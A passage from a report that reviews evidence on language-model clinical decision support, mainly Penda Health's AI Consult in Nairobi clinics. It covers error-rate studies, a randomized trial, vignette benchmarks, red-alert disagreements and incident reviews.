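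But the exemption removes a regulatory check partly because the law expects clinicians to be able to check a tool's advice themselves. The evidence suggests only that clinicians with access to the sources will often accept good advice and sometimes resist bad advice. Whether that is enough depends on how often a particular tool is wrong, how convincing its errors look and how badly they could hurt a patient.

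The guidance already says that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the review condition. Such a test could include deliberate errors with plausible citations and measure how often physicians keep a correct answer, as well as their average accuracy. It should also compare physicians who see advice with sources to physicians who see the same advice without them, which the dermatology study could not do.

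CORA was wrong in one decision out of eight, which left only 48 decisions for measuring how often physicians resisted bad advice. Estimating that rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 such decisions, or somewhat more if each physician contributes several. A study of the same size would include about that many if CORA were wrong in one decision out of four. If half the advice were wrong, there would be more, but the physicians would probably notice and become more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is usually right.

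## Results from clinics that use language model advice

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinicians have been able to consult a language model during visits since February 2024. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma and a supervised internship. Researchers have evaluated the tool, AI Consult, in the safety review mentioned earlier, a large study of error rates and a randomized trial. This gives them a rare chance to see whether decisions that experts grade more highly also improve patients' health.

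### What AI Consult reads and when it interrupts

The first version of AI Consult responded only when a clinician clicked a button. The version that Penda introduced in 2025 runs by itself, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe:

1. The clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (chief complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves to another field.
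2. The software sends GPT-4o what the clinician has entered for the visit so far, along with a summary of relevant guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of suitable responses.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can then leave the plan as it was.

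The model therefore receives only the patient information that the clinician has typed. Penda's prompt requires a red alert when vital signs are missing, but Penda relaxed the standard for missing details of the history because early versions raised so many alerts that clinicians might have begun to ignore them.

### Error rates in the 2025 study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The two groups saw 39,579 patients. For clinicians without access, the tool ran without showing them its output, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped write it.

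A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the seven weeks after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Its error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

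| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), so the percentages in the middle columns are not very reliable. But this disagreement can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because the physicians did not know which group they were grading.

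A more serious problem is that the panel graded written records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician examined a child's ears but did not write it down, the panel would probably have counted the examination as missing. Longer notes may therefore explain part of the large fall in history errors, but they are a weaker explanation for the falls in wrong diagnoses and inappropriate drugs.

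Clinicians also needed encouragement from management to act on the tool's alerts. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and statistically unclear. Penda then coached clinicians and told each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

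### Errors in records and harm to patients

The panel found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of the patients in that group who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they were not feeling better. The figure was 3.8% with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, and an unnecessary antibiotic usually does no immediate harm.

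Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. A rough calculation that ignores differences between clinicians suggests that the study could reliably detect a fall from 4.3% to about 3.4%, but not the smaller fall it observed. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of good treatment. Patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

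### The randomized trial

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began the trial they describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

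Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the group with the tool and 9% of the group without it. If failure was more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

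The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect. If the tool reduced failures by 16%, the same proportion by which diagnostic errors fell in the earlier study, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial with the same design would need more than 80,000 patients to detect that change reliably, so the result is compatible with the earlier reduction in errors.

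Some control clinicians may also have learned from the tool before the trial began. As the earlier study went on, clinicians with access to the tool made fewer mistakes that triggered a red alert. Unless the trial kept the same groups, some of these clinicians joined the control group and probably kept their better habits, which would have made the tool's effect look smaller.

The trial gives less information about rare harm. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. Even if they were right every time, the true rate of such harm could be as high as 1 in 1,600, because the trial had only about 4,700 patients. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that could mean 250 patients harmed. The trial also excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment, for whom bad advice might be most dangerous. Its abstract describes the assistance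 as safe, but the discussion includes a warning that the trial did not establish equal safety.

As in the 2025 study, the notes improved. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the specific actions that the researchers checked, such as correct use of antibiotics or treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure, did not clearly improve. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could easily have missed a benefit. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the results under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), which is accurate only if better notes reflect better decisions.

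Language model advice sometimes clearly helps patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer heard a heart murmur in an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her find it and says the child would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Finding a defect like this may take months or years to affect the child's health, so a 14-day trial would probably record none of the benefit.

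### Doctors and models on Kenyan vignettes

Expert graders favoured language models even more strongly when the models answered alone. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The answers came from 51 doctors, more than half in their first year of practice, and from five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. Six experienced family physicians scored the answers without being told who had written them, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which higher scores are better for every measure.

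| Quality | Doctors | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Omits little critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains little unnecessary material | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015, so the models had far more room to mention everything. The doctors were also advising a nurse and could leave out what a nurse already knows, whereas the models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The length and style of an answer may have revealed its source, and agreement between graders was often poor. However, the researchers had already discarded 231 incomplete or low-quality answers from the larger pool of doctors' answers, which helped the doctors.

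Even with these caveats, the result weakens the argument that a departure from physician judgment should be presumed an error. If doctors' answers often lack something critical, many departures from them will be improvements, and a model trained to agree with those doctors would learn to leave out the same things. The presumption makes more sense when the comparison is with experienced physicians. The study itself relied on family physicians with at least ten years' experience to set the standard that the younger doctors failed to meet. A higher average also does not show that any particular departure is safe.

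Vignettes also leave out the parts of care where a model may do worst. The nurse had already chosen which facts to include, and neither the doctors nor the models could examine the patient or ask questions. A doctor's short answer may reflect which drugs are in stock or what the patient can afford. Nobody acted on the advice, so the harm scores are predictions about hypothetical patients.

### When the tool and the clinician disagreed

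AI Consult's red alerts are a better test of the presumption that the model is wrong whenever it departs from a clinician's judgment, because each one marks a serious disagreement about a real patient. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered only 28.4% of their decisions justified. The panel had not seen the patients, and some clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not record. But at Penda, the presumption would have been wrong most of the time.

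Reviewing red alerts cannot reveal the problems that the model missed. In the 2025 study, a panel of physicians judged the diagnosis wrong in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last response about the diagnosis was green, and the treatment wrong in 33.6% of visits where its last response about treatment was green. A clinician who took the green tick as approval would often have been reassured about a plan that the panel considered wrong.

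The safety review of the first version appears to show that clinicians were more willing to follow bad advice than good. Of the harmful recommendations in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 58% appeared at least partly in the final notes. Clinicians followed helpful advice only about a quarter of the time, since they did not act on it in 362 visits, against the 118 in which it reduced a risk. (The abstract describes all 118 risks as fully removed, but in 51 visits the advice removed only part of the risk.)

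However, following good advice sometimes took more effort than following bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that in most of them the model's advice had supported a mistake the clinician had already made. A clinician could follow such advice by leaving the notes unchanged, but had to change something for good advice to have an effect. Part of the gap between 58% and 25% may therefore come from inertia. The model's failure in these cases resembles content steering, since its advice supported a plan that it should have flagged.

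### Trials in other health systems

Randomized trials from elsewhere are still scarce. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. The paper also cites a survey of 55 intervention studies, which found mixed clinical effects and often poor reporting.

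*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in the United States that compared AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, with usual care for patients with complex heart conditions. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other 2026 trials, one of a chatbot for primary care and one of a chatbot that eases the move from primary to specialist care. Other field studies concern paperwork more than advice. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a comparison of two scribes with usual documentation. The scribes improved some measures of burnout but still made clinically significant errors.

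### Documented incidents and their causes

Penda's staff can report any event in which care harmed a patient or nearly did. During the 2025 study they filed 12 reports, and reviewers examined the tool's part in each. In three, the record lacked the necessary information or the patient left too early for the tool to help. In six (three from each group), the tool had raised alerts that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. In the other three, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. The table lists both deaths and these three failures.

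| What happened | What the tool did | Was misjudged input information established as the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died | Raised several red alerts, hidden because the clinician was in the control group | No, the model had flagged the danger |
| An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died | Recommended oxygen and another check of the breathing, but the clinician may not have seen the alerts | No, the model had flagged the danger |
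| A clinician wrongly diagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer | Suggested no safer alternative | No |
| A patient in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug | Suggested no safer alternative | No |
| A clinician missed a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection | Suggested no safer alternative | No |

The reviewers concluded that the tool's advice created no new risk in any of the 12 cases. In both deaths, the greater danger was that good advice did not reach the clinician or did not change the patient's care.

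The safety review of the first version found that the model sometimes misread its input. In eight responses it misinterpreted a measurement, for example by treating an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, which is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. It also misread drug names and abbreviations, such as taking "FGC" ("fair general condition") to mean female genital circumcision. In other cases it seems to have overlooked something important. It gave inappropriate reassurance about an abnormal white blood cell count, and it did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, a possible sign of a dangerous ectopic pregnancy. Follow-up found no adverse outcomes from the harmful recommendations.

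Reports to regulators cover more products but contain less detail about causes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, a much wider group than language models. Harm was described in 16% of the reports and a near miss in 4%. Such reports cannot be used to estimate how common harm is, because nobody knows how many patients the devices were used on. They also rarely separate the effect of the software from that of the equipment or the people using it.

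Showing that misjudged information caused the missed *H. pylori* result would take a lot of work. The model may have received the positive result and given it too little weight. But the result may also have reached the record after the model's last check, or the model may have detected it and classified it as too minor for an alert. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need the exact text the model received and the same version of the model. They would then have to run the case many times with the result positive, negative and missing, as in the troponin experiment for omissions.

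Few incidents get that far, because someone first has to notice that something went wrong. If the woman with chest tightness saw a green tick beside "muscle strain" and had a heart attack a week later, she might go to a different hospital, where nobody would know that a model had checked her first visit. Clinicians also can't be relied on to report such problems. At Penda, they rated only 12.5% of the tool's responses. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that received less feedback in routine use than in its pilot, even as it spread to more than a thousand users.

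Penda is unusually well placed to investigate because it stores the model's inputs and outputs. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release these data from the trial, along with patient outcomes, within a year of publication. If the same version of GPT-4o is still available, researchers could then change one finding at a time in the inputs from visits that ended in treatment failure and see whether the model's advice changes.
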